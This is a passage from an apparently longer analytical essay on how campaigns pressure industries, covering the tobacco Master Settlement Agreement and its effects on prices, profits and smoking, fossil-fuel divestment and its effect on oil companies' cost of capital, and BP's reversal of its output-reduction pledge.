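Some of this was cheaper than it looked. RJ Reynolds had retired Joe Camel, the best-known cartoon, a year earlier.

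No state had won at trial. Mississippi settled for more than it had asked for, just before its trial was due to begin. Minnesota's trial was the first to start, but the two sides settled before it ended. Alabama never filed a lawsuit and still received a share.

The cigarette companies agreed to pay $250 billion despite their unbeaten record in court. Viscusi and Hersch say there was no apparent rationale for settling, but the documents had made that record a poor guide to future trials, and a defeat in one large state could have led to defeats in many others. Investors seem to have thought that settling would end the threat, since the companies' share prices rose on news that a settlement was likely.

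The states won through secret negotiations, in which a small group of attorneys general and company representatives agreed on the equivalent of a new tax and a set of regulations. No state legislature voted on the result. Viscusi and Hersch argue that this bypassed the normal checks on taxes and regulation. That's a serious drawback, but legislators had been free to impose the same tax and limits for decades, and the industry had been very good at persuading them not to.

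### Who paid

Each company's payments to the states depend on how many cigarettes it sells, although the states could have demanded a fixed sum as damages. In the mid-2000s the payments were equivalent to a tax of $0.33 a pack, or $0.40 including the four separate settlements.

Who pays depends heavily on whether the company owes a fixed penalty or a charge on each pack. If a pack sells for *p* and costs *c* to make and sell, and smokers buy *q* packs at that price, the company's profit is (*p* − *c*) × *q*. A fixed penalty *F* reduces this to (*p* − *c*) × *q* − *F*. The penalty is the same at every price, so the most profitable price does not change and shareholders bear the loss. A charge of *t* on each pack makes the profit (*p* − *c* − *t*) × *q*. Each pack now costs more to sell, so the company raises the price and smokers pay some or all of the charge.

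Smokers paid more than the full cost of the settlement. Economists estimate that a 10 percent rise in cigarette prices cuts purchases by only 4 to 7 percent, so smokers as a group spend more when prices go up. The companies would therefore have gained from raising prices together even before the settlement, but each risked losing customers to a competitor that didn't follow, and agreeing on a price would have broken antitrust law. Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon suggest in *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry* that the settlement may have eased both problems by raising every major company's costs at once.

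The price of a pack rose by $0.73 between 1998 and 1999. Coupons and promotions offset about $0.09 of that, so the net rise was $0.64, compared with a charge of $0.40. US sales fell by about 10 percent that year.

A rough calculation shows why this was good for the companies. Suppose a company used to sell 100 packs and earn *m* dollars on each, and now sells 90 and earns an extra $0.24 on each. Its profit has risen if 90 × (*m* + 0.24) > 100 × *m*, which is true whenever *m* is below $2.16. The company's margin must have been lower than that, because a pack cost only about $2.18 in shops before the settlement, and $0.63 of that was tax. Retailers and new state taxes took part of the $0.24, so the real gain was smaller.

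Sloan and colleagues compared the companies' results before the settlement with those from 1999 to 2002. Revenue from US tobacco sales rose. Profits recovered to their pre-1997 levels, though on average they were not clearly higher than in 1990–98. From the start of 1999 to the end of 2002, an investment in tobacco shares gained about 82 percent, compared with about 10 percent for one in similar industries. They concluded that the settlement "did no major harm to the companies".

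That seems right, but the share prices probably overstate how well the companies did. Tobacco shares had lagged behind those in similar industries before the settlement, perhaps because investors feared the lawsuits, so some of the later gain may have come from investors' relief. Sloan and colleagues also point out that the companies might have been worth even more if the states had never sued.

### Keeping out cheaper competitors

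Cigarette companies would have found it harder to pass on the charge if new companies could sell cigarettes without paying it. So states that wanted their full share of the money had to pass laws charging new companies the same amount per pack. A new company could get its money back after 25 years if it showed it had done nothing wrong. Viscusi and Hersch note that even the maker of a perfectly safe cigarette would have had to pay.

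This makes much more sense as protection for the companies that signed than as compensation for past deception, because a company founded in 1999 could not have deceived anyone in 1970. A common rule let the signers raise prices with less fear that a competitor would undercut them by 40 cents.

The protection was incomplete. Viscusi and Hersch's figures imply that the combined US market share of the four original signatories, two of which merged in 2004, fell from about 97 percent in 1998 to about 86 percent in 2005. Part of that decline came from Brown & Williamson selling some of its discount brands, but smokers were also switching to cheaper cigarettes from smaller companies.

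Liggett, which had the least to lose from breaking with the other companies, may have gained the most. It joined the settlement later, on terms that excused it from paying on sales up to roughly its old market share. By 2003 its share had doubled to 2.6 percent. An investment of $100 in its parent company in 1990 was worth $898 by the end of 2002, more than the same investment in any other tobacco company in Sloan and colleagues' study.

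### What happened to smoking

Americans bought 452 billion domestically made cigarettes in 1998, 408 billion in 1999 and 390 billion in 2002. Sales had already been falling, but the drop in 1999 was unusually steep.

In *The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption*, Sloan and Trogdon (2004) found that the settlements reduced smoking mainly by raising prices. According to Viscusi and Hersch's summary, the reduction was 13 percent among people aged 18 to 20 and 5 percent among older people. No one has shown effects nearly this large for the boycotts or the labels on exported packs.

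The settlement reduced smoking without doing the companies much harm. Campaigners often measure success by the damage to a company, and some had wanted a fixed penalty for that reason. A fixed penalty would have hurt shareholders more but probably left more people smoking.

The advertising limits clearly changed where the companies advertised. In 2005 dollars, spending on outdoor advertising fell from $353 million in 1998 to $10 million in 2005, and on magazine advertising from $337 million to $45 million. Over the same years, discounts and promotional payments to retailers rose from $3.4 billion to $10.6 billion. The companies moved their marketing money into making cigarettes cheaper, which partly offset the price rise that was reducing smoking.

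State taxes, which didn't require the companies' agreement, did more to raise prices in the following decade. Twenty states added a dollar or more per pack between 1998 and 2008, and New York's tax rose from $0.56 to $2.75.

### What happened to the money

The states spent little of the settlement money on reducing smoking. From 2000 to 2005, they put 3.5 percent of it, or $1.94 billion, into tobacco control and 23 percent into budget shortfalls. Payments to tobacco growers and economic aid to tobacco regions came to $2.01 billion, slightly more than the amount for tobacco control.

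The payments also gave the states a reason to keep the companies in business. Many states had borrowed against future settlement income. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond, which threatened its next payment to the states. Bonds backed by settlement payments lost 20 percent of their value, and California canceled a planned sale of them. The Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict.

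A government that depends on yearly payments from cigarette companies will find it harder to end cigarette sales.

### The lawsuits after the settlement

The companies' settlement with the states did not stop individual smokers from suing, and because of the Minnesota case, smokers could now read millions of pages of company documents. Viscusi and Hersch suggest that the settlement's $250 billion also changed jurors' idea of a large award.

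In 2000 a Florida jury awarded $145 billion to smokers in a class action. The state's supreme court threw out the award in 2006 but let former members of the class rely on the jury's main findings, so they no longer had to prove that cigarettes are addictive or that the companies had concealed information. About 8,000 of them filed their own suits. By the end of 2013, smokers or their families had won 71 of the 105 trials.

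Appeals have usually cut the largest awards, so the sums in headlines are often far higher than what the companies finally paid. In 2002 a California jury ordered Philip Morris to pay one smoker $28 billion, but after a new trial the award was $13.8 million.

The federal government had brought its own case in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress wrote to fight organized crime. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. Higher courts left most of the judgment in place.

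The government had asked for $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law did not allow this. Kessler could only order the companies to change their future conduct. She told them to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar", publish corrections of their past statements, and keep making internal documents public. The companies continued to sell cigarettes, although the judgment was among the most damning that a US court has issued against an industry.

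### Regulation without a ban

In 2009 Congress gave the FDA the power to regulate cigarettes. Companies had to disclose their ingredients to the agency. They could no longer call cigarettes "light" or "mild", or add flavors such as cloves, although menthol remained legal. Viscusi and Hersch expected the fees that fund the regulation to add about $0.06 to the price of a pack.

The law also forbids the FDA from banning all cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero. The agency can still require large changes to cigarettes, but only Congress can ban them.

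Philip Morris, which had about half the US market, supported the law. Its main competitors opposed it, and some called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Limits on advertising and new products make it harder for smaller companies to win customers, so these limits can favor the market leader even when they burden every company. Philip Morris may also have wanted to look responsible.

### A ban by date of birth

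The United Kingdom has gone further with its Tobacco and Vapes Act, which became law on April 29, 2026. From January 1, 2027, the act will ban shops from selling tobacco to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009, so the legal age will in effect rise by one year every year. The banned products include cigarettes, cigars, chewing tobacco and heated tobacco, according to WHO's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2026). All adults can still buy vapes and nicotine pouches.

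The UK Parliament has granted this core-product demand, but the law works very slowly. The UK has 5.3 million smokers (UK Government, *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law*, 2026), and those who are old enough can keep buying cigarettes for the rest of their lives.

The delay makes the ban much cheaper for companies. In the earlier worked example, an immediate ban on its main product costs the firm 90. Suppose instead that sales would have stayed level forever and that the ban shrinks them evenly to nothing over *T* years. If investors discount future profits at a rate *r*, the share of the product's value that the firm loses is

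(1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*).

With a discount rate of 8 percent and a period of 50 years, that is about a quarter, so the ban costs the firm about 22. The firm still won't volunteer, because this is far more than the 5 in damage the campaign can do. But it has less reason to fight the law, since lobbying that lowers the chance of a ban by ten percentage points is now worth about 2 instead of 9. The delay also helps with voters, because adults who already smoke lose nothing.

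The health benefits will also come slowly, for the same reason. *New year, new smokefree future*, by ASH, a charity that campaigned for the law, cites projections that smoking among people aged 14 to 30 will fall from 11.2 percent in 2023 to almost zero by 2050, and that the ban will prevent 154,800 deaths by 2100. Smoking now kills about 60,000 people a year in England.

These projections depend on later governments keeping the law and on shops obeying it. New Zealand passed a similar ban in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024, before the ban took effect. Older friends can also buy cigarettes for younger ones, though the British law forbids this.

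### Is Philip Morris International leaving cigarettes?

Some of the industry's reaction to the British law was positive. Peter Nixon, who runs the UK business of Philip Morris International (PMI), called the Act "a step forward" in *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act* (2026). PMI was once Altria's foreign arm. Besides cigarettes, it now sells vapes, ZYN nicotine pouches and IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it.

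PMI calls these its smoke-free products and wants them to provide two thirds of its revenue by 2030, according to Euromonitor International's *Philip Morris International Inc in Tobacco* (2026). They provided 41 percent in the third quarter of 2025. PMI once got almost all its revenue from cigarettes, and no law forced it to make this change.

But PMI has added the new products without giving up cigarettes. In the same quarter, it sold 157.9 billion cigarettes and 46.9 billion smoke-free units. It sold 3.2 percent fewer cigarettes than a year earlier, but higher prices raised revenue from cigarettes and other burned tobacco by 4.3 percent. Marlboro reached its largest market share since 2008, whereas a company trying to leave the business would presumably let its leading brand shrink.

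Insider Monkey's *Philip Morris (PM) Passed 40% Smoke-Free Revenue, but Cigarettes Did the Growing* reports that smoke-free products made up just over 40 percent of Philip Morris International's (PMI) revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Sales of burned tobacco grew by 6.4 percent and smoke-free sales by 4.1 percent. PMI would have to raise the smoke-free share by about six percentage points a year to reach its target, but the share has hardly moved over the past year.

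Whether PMI is replacing its core product depends partly on how that product is defined. The company has replaced some of its cigarettes, but it has not given up nicotine, and the new products are addictive too. Public-health campaigners disagree about how much this matters. A smoker who switches completely probably avoids a lot of harm, while a teenager who starts on nicotine pouches gains nothing.

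The new products make giving up cigarettes less costly for PMI. A worldwide ban would once have cost the company nearly all its revenue. It would now cost a little under 60 percent, or less if many smokers switched to IQOS. That is still far more than PMI could lose to any boycott. But if it ever reaches its 2030 target, it might do better under a cigarette ban than competitors with fewer alternatives to sell, which could give it a commercial reason to support one.

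## Does selling shares put financial pressure on oil companies?

Tobacco-control groups tried divestment alongside boycotts and lawsuits, but the campaign against fossil fuels started with divestment. Students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania began the first fossil-fuel divestment campaign in 2011. That year, Hampshire College in Massachusetts became the first college to sell its fossil-fuel holdings, according to *Divestment*, a 2020 report by Quigley, Bugden and Odgers for the University of Cambridge.

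The idea spread after July 2012, when Bill McKibben, co-founder of the climate group 350.org, wrote an article for *Rolling Stone* based on figures from the Carbon Tracker Initiative. Carbon Tracker had estimated that the world could emit 565 billion tons of carbon dioxide by 2050 and still keep warming below 2°C, but that burning all known reserves of coal, oil and gas would release 2,795 billion. *Voice Through Divestment* (Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo, 2023) reports that burning the reserves of the 200 listed companies with the largest holdings would release 745 billion tons. If the limit applied evenly, these companies could burn only enough to release 149 billion tons and would have to leave 80 percent of their reserves in the ground.

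That is a core-product demand, but the campaigners mostly addressed it to investors. In November 2012, 350.org began asking universities, churches and pension funds to stop buying fossil-fuel shares and bonds immediately and to sell those they held within five years. Like a perimetric boycott, this asks an institution only to cut a tie. Most had little to lose. *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013), an Oxford study, estimated that American university endowments held about 2 to 3 percent of their assets in fossil-fuel shares. A few institutions had more at stake. Cambridge had only 2.8 percent of its endowment in fossil fuels, but it invested through outside managers and would have had to drop them to divest fully, which its investment office estimated would cost about £40 million a year.

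The campaigners hoped to make companies leave fossil fuels in the ground or switch to cleaner energy, and to make governments tax carbon or ban drilling. Selling shares could help by making it more expensive for the companies to raise money, or by damaging their reputation so badly that politicians felt free to regulate them.

### How much money has moved

The campaign grew very quickly and then slowed. The 2014 and 2015 figures below come from 350.org's *Divestment Commitments Pass the $3.4 trillion Mark at COP21* (2015), and the 2020 figures from Quigley and colleagues. The last two rows come from Stand.earth, the advocacy group that maintains the campaign's database, through its *1485 institutions with assets over $39.2 Trillion* (2021) and an interview in CleanTechnica's *Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2025).

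| Date | Institutions with a commitment | Everything they manage |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 181 | $50 billion |
| December 2015 | over 500 | $3.4 trillion |
| May 2020 | 1,195 | $14.14 trillion |
| October 2021 | 1,485 | $39.2 trillion |
| November 2025 | 1,667 | $40.76 trillion |

The right-hand column counts all the assets of every institution that has promised some divestment, including assets unrelated to oil. Cambridge was on the list in 2020 because it had excluded coal and tar sands, although it still held other fossil-fuel investments.

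If every institution on the 2025 list had held 2 to 5 percent of its assets in fossil-fuel shares and sold them all, they would have sold roughly $0.8 trillion to $2 trillion in shares. The real figure must be well below that, since many commitments are partial. Institutional investors still held over $6.5 trillion in fossil-fuel shares and bonds in June 2026, according to Urgewald's *Investing in Climate Chaos 2026* (2026).

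### Why a sale barely moves the price

When a university sells its Exxon shares, the money comes from another investor. Exxon receives nothing and pays nothing. The sale can affect the company only indirectly, through these steps:

1. The other investors already own as many oil shares as they want, so they will take more only at a lower price.
2. A lower price means a higher return for the buyer. If investors expect a share to pay $8 a year forever, it returns 8 percent at a price of $100 and about 8.4 percent at $95.
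3. The return that investors require is the company's *cost of capital*. A new oil field now has to earn 8.4 percent to be worth their money.
4. The company drops projects that would have earned between 8 and 8.4 percent, so it grows more slowly.

Selling shares puts financial pressure on an oil company only if it lowers the share price. If other investors will buy the shares without a higher return, the price stays the same and the company has no financial reason to change its plans.

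Investors who own a lot of oil shares might want a higher return because their portfolios are less balanced. But this matters only to the extent that oil shares move differently from the rest of the market. If the two always rose and fell by the same proportion, an investor could swap one for the other without taking extra risk.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, turn this argument into a formula. They divide shares into "clean" and "dirty", and suppose that some investors refuse to hold the dirty ones. A dirty company's cost of capital then rises, relative to a clean company's, by approximately

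*m* × *s* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*) × (1 − *ρ*²).

Here *m* is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, *s* is the dirty companies' share of the stock market, and *γ* is the share of wealth belonging to investors who refuse to hold them. *γ*/(1 − *γ*) is the ratio of the sellers' wealth to the wealth of the investors who have to buy their shares. The correlation between clean and dirty shares is *ρ*, so the last term is the part of the risk in dirty shares that is not shared by clean ones.

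In a 2023 presentation, Berk and van Binsbergen set *m* at 6 percent, *s* at 27 percent, *γ* at 2 percent and *ρ* at 0.93. That gives

0.06 × 0.27 × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.00004,

which they report as 0.44 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

If an oil company wants to spend $1 billion on a new field and investors require an 8 percent annual return, the field has to earn $80 million a year. Divestment on this scale raises that amount by about $44,000. No one can forecast an oil field's profits that precisely, so the company would make the same decision.

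The effect grows as more investors refuse to hold the shares, because fewer people are left to absorb them:

| Share of wealth refusing to hold dirty shares | Rise in cost of capital (basis points) | Extra yearly profit needed on $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.4 | $0.04 million |
| 33 percent | 11 | $1.1 million |
| 50 percent | 22 | $2.2 million |
| 80 percent | 88 | $8.8 million |

The second row uses the highest estimate of *γ* that Berk and van Binsbergen cite, which comes from industry groups that promote this kind of investing. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that the objectors would need to own more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect.

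A weakness of the estimate is that its "dirty" group, the companies left out of a socially responsible stock index called the FTSE4Good, contains far more than oil. Oil shares alone probably move less closely with the rest of the market, which would increase the effect, but they are also a smaller part of the market, which would reduce it. As a hypothetical example, suppose oil is 4 percent of the market, has a correlation of 0.6 with the rest, and is 1.5 times as volatile. The effect would then be about 0.7 basis points, which is still negligible.

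Berk and van Binsbergen also checked what happened when companies joined or left the index. Joining raised a company's share price by about 0.24 percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

### Loans and bonds

Campaigners might do better to target lenders. Quigley and colleagues point out that most new money for fossil fuels comes from bank loans and bonds. An investor who refuses to buy a new bond withholds money from the company itself, unlike someone who sells an existing share. Ansar and colleagues thought that loans would also be easier to cut off, because fairly few banks provide them, and that coal companies and marginal projects would suffer most.

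Some investors have begun refusing to lend to oil companies. BNP Paribas Asset Management no longer lends to companies that explore for or produce oil and gas. In June 2026 an association of 12 large Swiss pension funds and insurers advised its members to stop buying the debt of ExxonMobil, Chevron, Saudi Aramco and four other companies.

But lenders can be replaced too. Nadia Ameli, a professor of climate finance, says in *Trillions for oil* (Mayer, 2025) that some banks had cut their lending to the industry but the total stayed the same, so "someone else stepped in". About 60 of the world's largest banks have provided the industry with roughly $7 trillion since the 2015 Paris Agreement. A refusal to lend will hurt most where the borrower has few other lenders.

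### Who sold and who bought

For *Divestment From Fossil Fuels* (2025), Trouvé and Naef collected more than 30 million records of investors' holdings in 312 fossil-fuel companies from 2004 to 2021. Most research on divestment relies instead on investors' announcements.

Some churches, universities and public funds sold their oil shares, but Trouvé and Naef found that divestment was very rare among large investors in general. Most short-term selling followed changes in energy prices, as investors sold when oil became cheaper. Over longer periods, Trouvé and Naef found a weak link between selling and the likelihood of new climate policy, but only a few investors seem to have sold for that reason.

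The divestment data are patchy. Investors have to report only large holdings, so one whose stake falls below the threshold can look as if it has sold everything. That error would exaggerate divestment, which makes the finding that divestment is rare more convincing. But many universities are too small to appear in the data at all.

*Beyond Divestment* (Queen Mary University of London, 2023) reports that 47 percent of BP's shareholders and 54 percent of Shell's had reduced their stakes. But the largest shareholders, which include the world's biggest asset managers, bought enough shares to offset these sales. Only 60 institutions had sold all their shares in both companies.

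Some of the apparent sellers were still investing in oil. Of the 20 investors that had cut their BP holdings most, five had bought more Shell shares, and of the 20 that had cut their Shell holdings most, seven had bought more BP shares. They may simply have thought one company was better value than the other.

### What happens to share prices

If Berk and van Binsbergen are right, an announcement that a university will sell its oil shares should have almost no effect on their price. Two event studies found larger effects. An event study compares a share's return around an event with the return one would expect from the market as a whole. The difference is the *abnormal return*.

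*Market reaction to fossil fuel divestment announcements* covers 116 announcements between 2014 and 2019 and 51 fossil-fuel companies listed in the United States. The average abnormal returns were:

| Trading days around the announcement | Abnormal return |
|---|---|
| The day itself | −0.07% |
| 2 before to 2 after | −0.35% |
| 10 before to 10 after | −0.66% |
| 2 before to 30 after | −3.53% |
| 2 before to 60 after | −5.19% |

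The campaign probably did not cause the larger losses in the lower rows. Announcements came about every 13 trading days, so the longest period in the table would contain about five, and the study counts the same bad weeks several times. A loss of 5 percent in every such period would add up to nearly 20 percent a year. Fossil-fuel shares were much more likely doing badly for other reasons, a possibility the study raises. Changes in the oil price explained more of the variation over five days than all the features of the announcements combined.

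The five-day figure, a fall of 0.35 percent, is more believable. It is small, but several times what the cost-of-capital formula would predict. If investors require a return of 8 percent, a rise of 0.44 basis points in that return lowers the price of a $100 share by about 5 cents, compared with 35 cents for a 0.35 percent fall.

Becht and colleagues suspected that what mattered was how many people heard about an announcement. The movement has produced over 1,700 of them, as Becht wrote in a later article for the ECGI, a corporate-governance institute, but only some spread widely. The 2023 version of the study used Twitter data to pick out the 25 days between 2014 and 2021 when divestment news spread most, and measured abnormal returns over three days for several groups of US companies:

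- Companies on the campaign's list of 200 targets lost 0.9 percent.
- Other coal, oil and gas companies lost 0.4 percent.
- Heavy emitters in other industries, such as cement and airlines, lost 0.2 percent.
- Companies with top marks for environmental management lost nothing measurable.

Investors who divest from fossil fuels don't sell cement shares, so their selling can't explain why the third group's shares fell. Becht and colleagues think investors took the announcements as a sign that governments would soon restrict carbon emissions.

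Their best example is Ireland, whose parliament voted in January 2017 to make the national investment fund sell its fossil-fuel shares, and passed the final law in July 2018. The fund held only €72 million of these shares. Yet the 40 US companies with the largest reserves lost $31 billion in market value in the week around the first vote and $21 billion in the week around the second, even though the fund held shares in just 16 of them.

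A small Irish fund is unlikely to have done this by itself. The second period also included 11 July 2018, when the price of crude oil fell by about 7 percent. Divestment news also spreads most when people are already talking about the climate, and tweets about divestment peaked around the Paris summit in 2015. Other news may therefore have caused some of the losses. Becht and colleagues found no similar pattern on days when hardly anyone tweeted about divestment, but those were probably also days with little climate news.

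### Stigma and the fear of new laws

In the Oxford report, Ansar and colleagues had expected the direct effects to be small. They calculated that universities and public pension funds could sell at most $240 billion to $600 billion of oil and gas shares, and noted that only about 80 of more than 1,000 likely institutions had ever substantially divested from tobacco. They thought stigma was a far greater threat to the companies.

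In their account, a campaign starts with religious groups and similar organizations, spreads to prestigious universities and cities, and finally reaches the wider market. By then the industry has a bad name, so politicians, some suppliers and some job applicants keep their distance, and a carbon tax begins to look possible. Investors with no moral objection to oil then value the shares less because they expect lower profits.

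This can have a much larger effect than a change in the cost of capital. The share in the example pays $8 a year and costs $100. If investors come to believe there is a one in ten chance that a new law will soon wipe out the company's profits, the expected payment falls to $7.20 and the price to $90. That is a loss of $10, compared with 5 cents from the cost-of-capital formula. It doesn't matter who owns the shares, since every potential buyer will account for the same risk.

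It is harder to establish whether divestment brings such laws closer. Ansar and colleagues found that restrictive legislation followed almost every earlier divestment campaign they reviewed. But public anger can produce both a divestment campaign and a law, and sometimes the threat of regulation comes before divestment. Several US pension funds said they sold tobacco shares in the 1990s partly because the government was moving to regulate cigarettes.

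Later evidence has the same problem. Becht and colleagues show that widely shared divestment pledges became common in the United States from 2014, while states, cities and companies began making net-zero commitments (promises to cut their emissions to almost nothing) only in 2017. Countries with such commitments also had more divestment pledges. They say this doesn't prove causation, and a country with many voters worried about climate change would probably have more of both.

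Ireland fits the Oxford argument best. A Catholic charity began the campaign in 2016, Trinity College Dublin pledged to divest that December, and the first parliamentary vote came a month later. In 2021 Ireland passed a climate law that ended new licenses for oil and gas exploration. This did restrict the product, but Ireland produces very little oil and gas, so the industry had little to defend there.

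Stigma can also provoke laws that protect the industry, and some governments now penalize institutions that try to divest from fossil fuels. Becht takes this as evidence that divestment works, since nobody would bother to ban a harmless gesture. But politicians sometimes do, and a campaign that provokes such laws makes further divestment harder.

The Oxford report also predicted that coal would suffer more than oil, because coal companies are smaller and their shares are harder to sell. The study of 116 announcements found no clear difference between coal and oil and gas over five days, and oil and gas did worse over the longer periods. But the study is a poor test of the prediction, because it counts Peabody, a coal company, as an oil and gas firm, and its coal group includes Rio Tinto and Vale, which mainly mine other things.

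### Giving up a vote

Critics of divestment object that it transfers shares to people who care less about the climate. Investors who sell also lose their votes on company policy and directors. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend buying shares and using the votes, partly because this takes much less money than changing a company's cost of capital.

Most institutions in the campaign owned too few shares for their votes to matter much. Ireland's fund owned 21,350 of Exxon's 4.3 billion shares, or about one in 200,000. It could not have changed Exxon's policy by voting, but its decision to sell made international news. Becht and colleagues therefore describe announcing a sale as a form of "voice", meaning an attempt to influence a company by speaking up. An investor who sells without announcing it does not have this influence.

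The objection that selling shares gives up influence is much stronger for a large pension fund, which can get meetings with directors and organize other shareholders. PFZW, a Dutch fund, tried this for two years, then in 2024 sold its shares in 310 oil and gas producers and kept those in seven. It had concluded that most companies would not change their business to fit the Paris Agreement. Richard Brooks, in Stand.earth's *Global Fossil Fuel Divestment Surpasses 1600+ Commitments*, calls talking to the companies "a proven futile strategy". The Independent Petroleum Association of America has promoted talking to companies as the better alternative to divestment, which suggests that oil producers prefer it.

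There isn't much evidence on which approach reduces emissions. Mayer mentions a US study in which emissions fell at companies where green funds owned more of the shares, but green funds may choose companies that were going to cut emissions anyway. Mayer also mentions a review which found that divestment could lower a company's value but did not seem to affect its emissions.

An investor can combine negotiating with selling. The Church of England first negotiates with a company, then sells its shares publicly if the company refuses to change, and says it may buy them back if the company improves. This gives the company a reason to concede, which a permanent exit does not.

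### How large the disruption cost has been

Divestment has cost oil companies almost nothing. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that it lowers a company's value by about 0.05 percent, and judging by the ownership data, other investors readily buy the shares that campaigners sell.

The publicity may have cost more. If the campaign caused all 25 of the losses that Becht and colleagues measured, and all were permanent, the average targeted US company would have lost about a fifth of its value over eight years. That average gives a small coal company as much weight as Exxon. In dollars, the losses totaled $87 billion across all the US targets, or about a quarter of what Exxon alone was worth at the end of 2017. The true cost is probably much lower, because other news must have caused some of the losses.

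Even a fifth would be far less than the cost of leaving 80 percent of reserves in the ground. The industry has also done well in the meantime. BP and Shell are worth much more than when countries signed the Paris Agreement, and the world burned record amounts of oil, gas and coal in 2024.

A company also can't recover most of this loss by giving in. If its shares have fallen because investors expect a carbon tax, investors will still expect it after one company promises to drill less. The best way for the company to raise its share price may be to lobby against the tax.

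## What have oil companies conceded to campaigners and courts?

Since the divestment campaign began, the big oil companies have published climate reports, plugged leaks and started renewable-energy businesses. Very few have promised to produce less oil and gas. BP made the boldest promise, saying in 2020 that it would cut output by 40 percent within ten years, but it dropped the plan in less than five.

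### From reports to wells

The table sorts typical concessions by how close they come to production.

| Concession | Example | Effect on oil and gas sales |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | ExxonMobil published a report on climate risks in 2018, after 62 percent of shareholder votes backed a proposal for one | None |
| Cleaner operations | BP cut the emissions from operations it controls by about 38 percent from 2019 | Almost none |
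| Low-carbon investment | BP planned to spend more than $6.5 billion a year on it | Indirect: it leaves less money for new wells |
| Lower output | BP promised to produce 40 percent less | Direct |

Oil companies have made the most progress in cutting emissions from their own operations. BP had aimed for a cut of only 20 percent by 2025. TotalEnergies (2026), the French oil company, reports that it has cut its operational emissions by 28 percent since 2015 and its methane emissions by 65 percent since 2020. Some of these cuts probably paid for themselves, since methane is the main component of natural gas and a company that stops a leak can sell the gas. A company can also improve its figures by selling a high-emission field.

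About 90 percent of Shell's emissions come from customers burning its products, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Eliminating all emissions from its own operations would therefore cut Shell's total by only about a tenth if it sold the same amount of fuel.

Oil companies have invested little in low-carbon energy. The International Energy Agency estimated that oil and gas companies put about $20 billion into clean energy in 2022, or 2.5 percent of their capital spending, and a little under 4 percent in 2023. More than half of the 2022 money came from four European companies: Equinor, TotalEnergies, Shell and BP.

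BP was once far above that average. In *Growing shareholder value* (2025), it announced a new strategy that cut spending on "transition" businesses by more than $5 billion a year, to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion. The new level is 10 to 15 percent of its planned capital spending, down from roughly 40 percent. "Transition" businesses include biofuels and charging points for electric cars. Low-carbon energy in the narrower sense, such as wind, solar and hydrogen, gets less than $0.8 billion a year, or about 6 percent at most.

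### BP's promise to shrink

BP changed its 2030 target twice. The figures below are in barrels of oil equivalent, a unit that combines oil and gas. The first figure is calculated from the percentages.

| Date | Plan for 2030 | Daily output in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 40 percent below 2019 | about 1.6 million |
| February 2023 | 25 percent below 2019 | 2 million |
| February 2025 | Growth in oil and gas | 2.3 to 2.5 million |

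Even the original promise was weaker than it looked. It excluded BP's stake of nearly 20 percent in Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. BP also planned to meet the promise partly by selling fields, and the buyers could keep producing from them.

The reversal was also less dramatic than it sounded. BP produced 2.36 million barrels a day in 2024, so the new target leaves little room for growth, as Argus Media's *BP raises oil and gas output goal in strategy reset* (2025) points out. The target is still 6 to 14 percent below the 2019 level. BP gave up most of the decline it had planned, so its 2030 target is now around 800,000 barrels a day higher than in the 2020 plan.

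BP kept the concessions that cost it less money. In its 2025 announcement, it retired all its August 2020 targets but included a goal of cutting operational emissions by 45 to 50 percent by 2030. According to Reuters' *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift* (2025), BP also dropped its target of a 20 to 30 percent cut in emissions from its supply chain and customers. It now aims to lower the carbon intensity of its products, meaning emissions per unit of energy sold, by up to 10 percent.

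Shell did something similar. In 2021 it expected its oil output to fall by 1 to 2 percent a year. In 2023 it said that output had already fallen to the level planned for 2030, largely because it had sold its Texas shale fields to ConocoPhillips, and that it would now keep output steady. The sale reduced Shell's own production without closing the fields, much as Philip Morris could have left the tobacco business without taking Marlboro off the market.

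### How much was the oil price?

BP made its promise during the pandemic, when demand for oil had collapsed because people had stopped flying and commuting. It halved its dividend on the day it announced the new strategy. BP weakened the promise in February 2023, when it reported a record annual profit of about $28 billion. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed oil and gas prices very high.

Giving up production costs an oil company much more when the price of oil is high. Suppose a company can produce an extra million barrels a day at a cost of $40 each. If oil sells for $45, leaving it in the ground costs the company $5 a barrel, or about $1.8 billion a year. At $80, the same concession costs $40 a barrel, or $14.6 billion a year, which is eight times as much.

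Campaign pressure changed much less over this period. The number of institutions with divestment commitments kept rising after 2020, though more slowly, so a halt in divestment does not explain BP's retreat. Murray Auchincloss, BP's chief executive in 2025, blamed the pandemic, the war and changing attitudes among governments. He told Reuters that demand for oil and gas was stronger than BP would have expected five years earlier. Riviera quoted him as saying that BP had gone "too far, too fast".

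Executives often blame a bad strategy on outside events, but the timing supports Auchincloss here.

Prices don't fully explain the European companies' promises. ExxonMobil and Chevron faced the same price collapse in 2020 and cut their spending, but neither promised to shrink its oil business over the following decade. The European companies' investors and governments cared more about the climate, which probably affected what the companies promised. Pressure from the movement may have turned a decision to invest less into a public target, which then became too expensive to keep.

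A different kind of shareholder pressure also helped to end it. By February 2025, when BP was doing worse than Shell and Exxon, the US hedge fund Elliott Investment Management had built a stake of about 5 percent in BP. A fund with that much stock can threaten directors' jobs. Elliott was also asking for something BP expected to be profitable, so conceding would cost the company little or even make it money. Churches and universities didn't hold enough stock to threaten directors, and BP didn't expect to profit from what they asked for.

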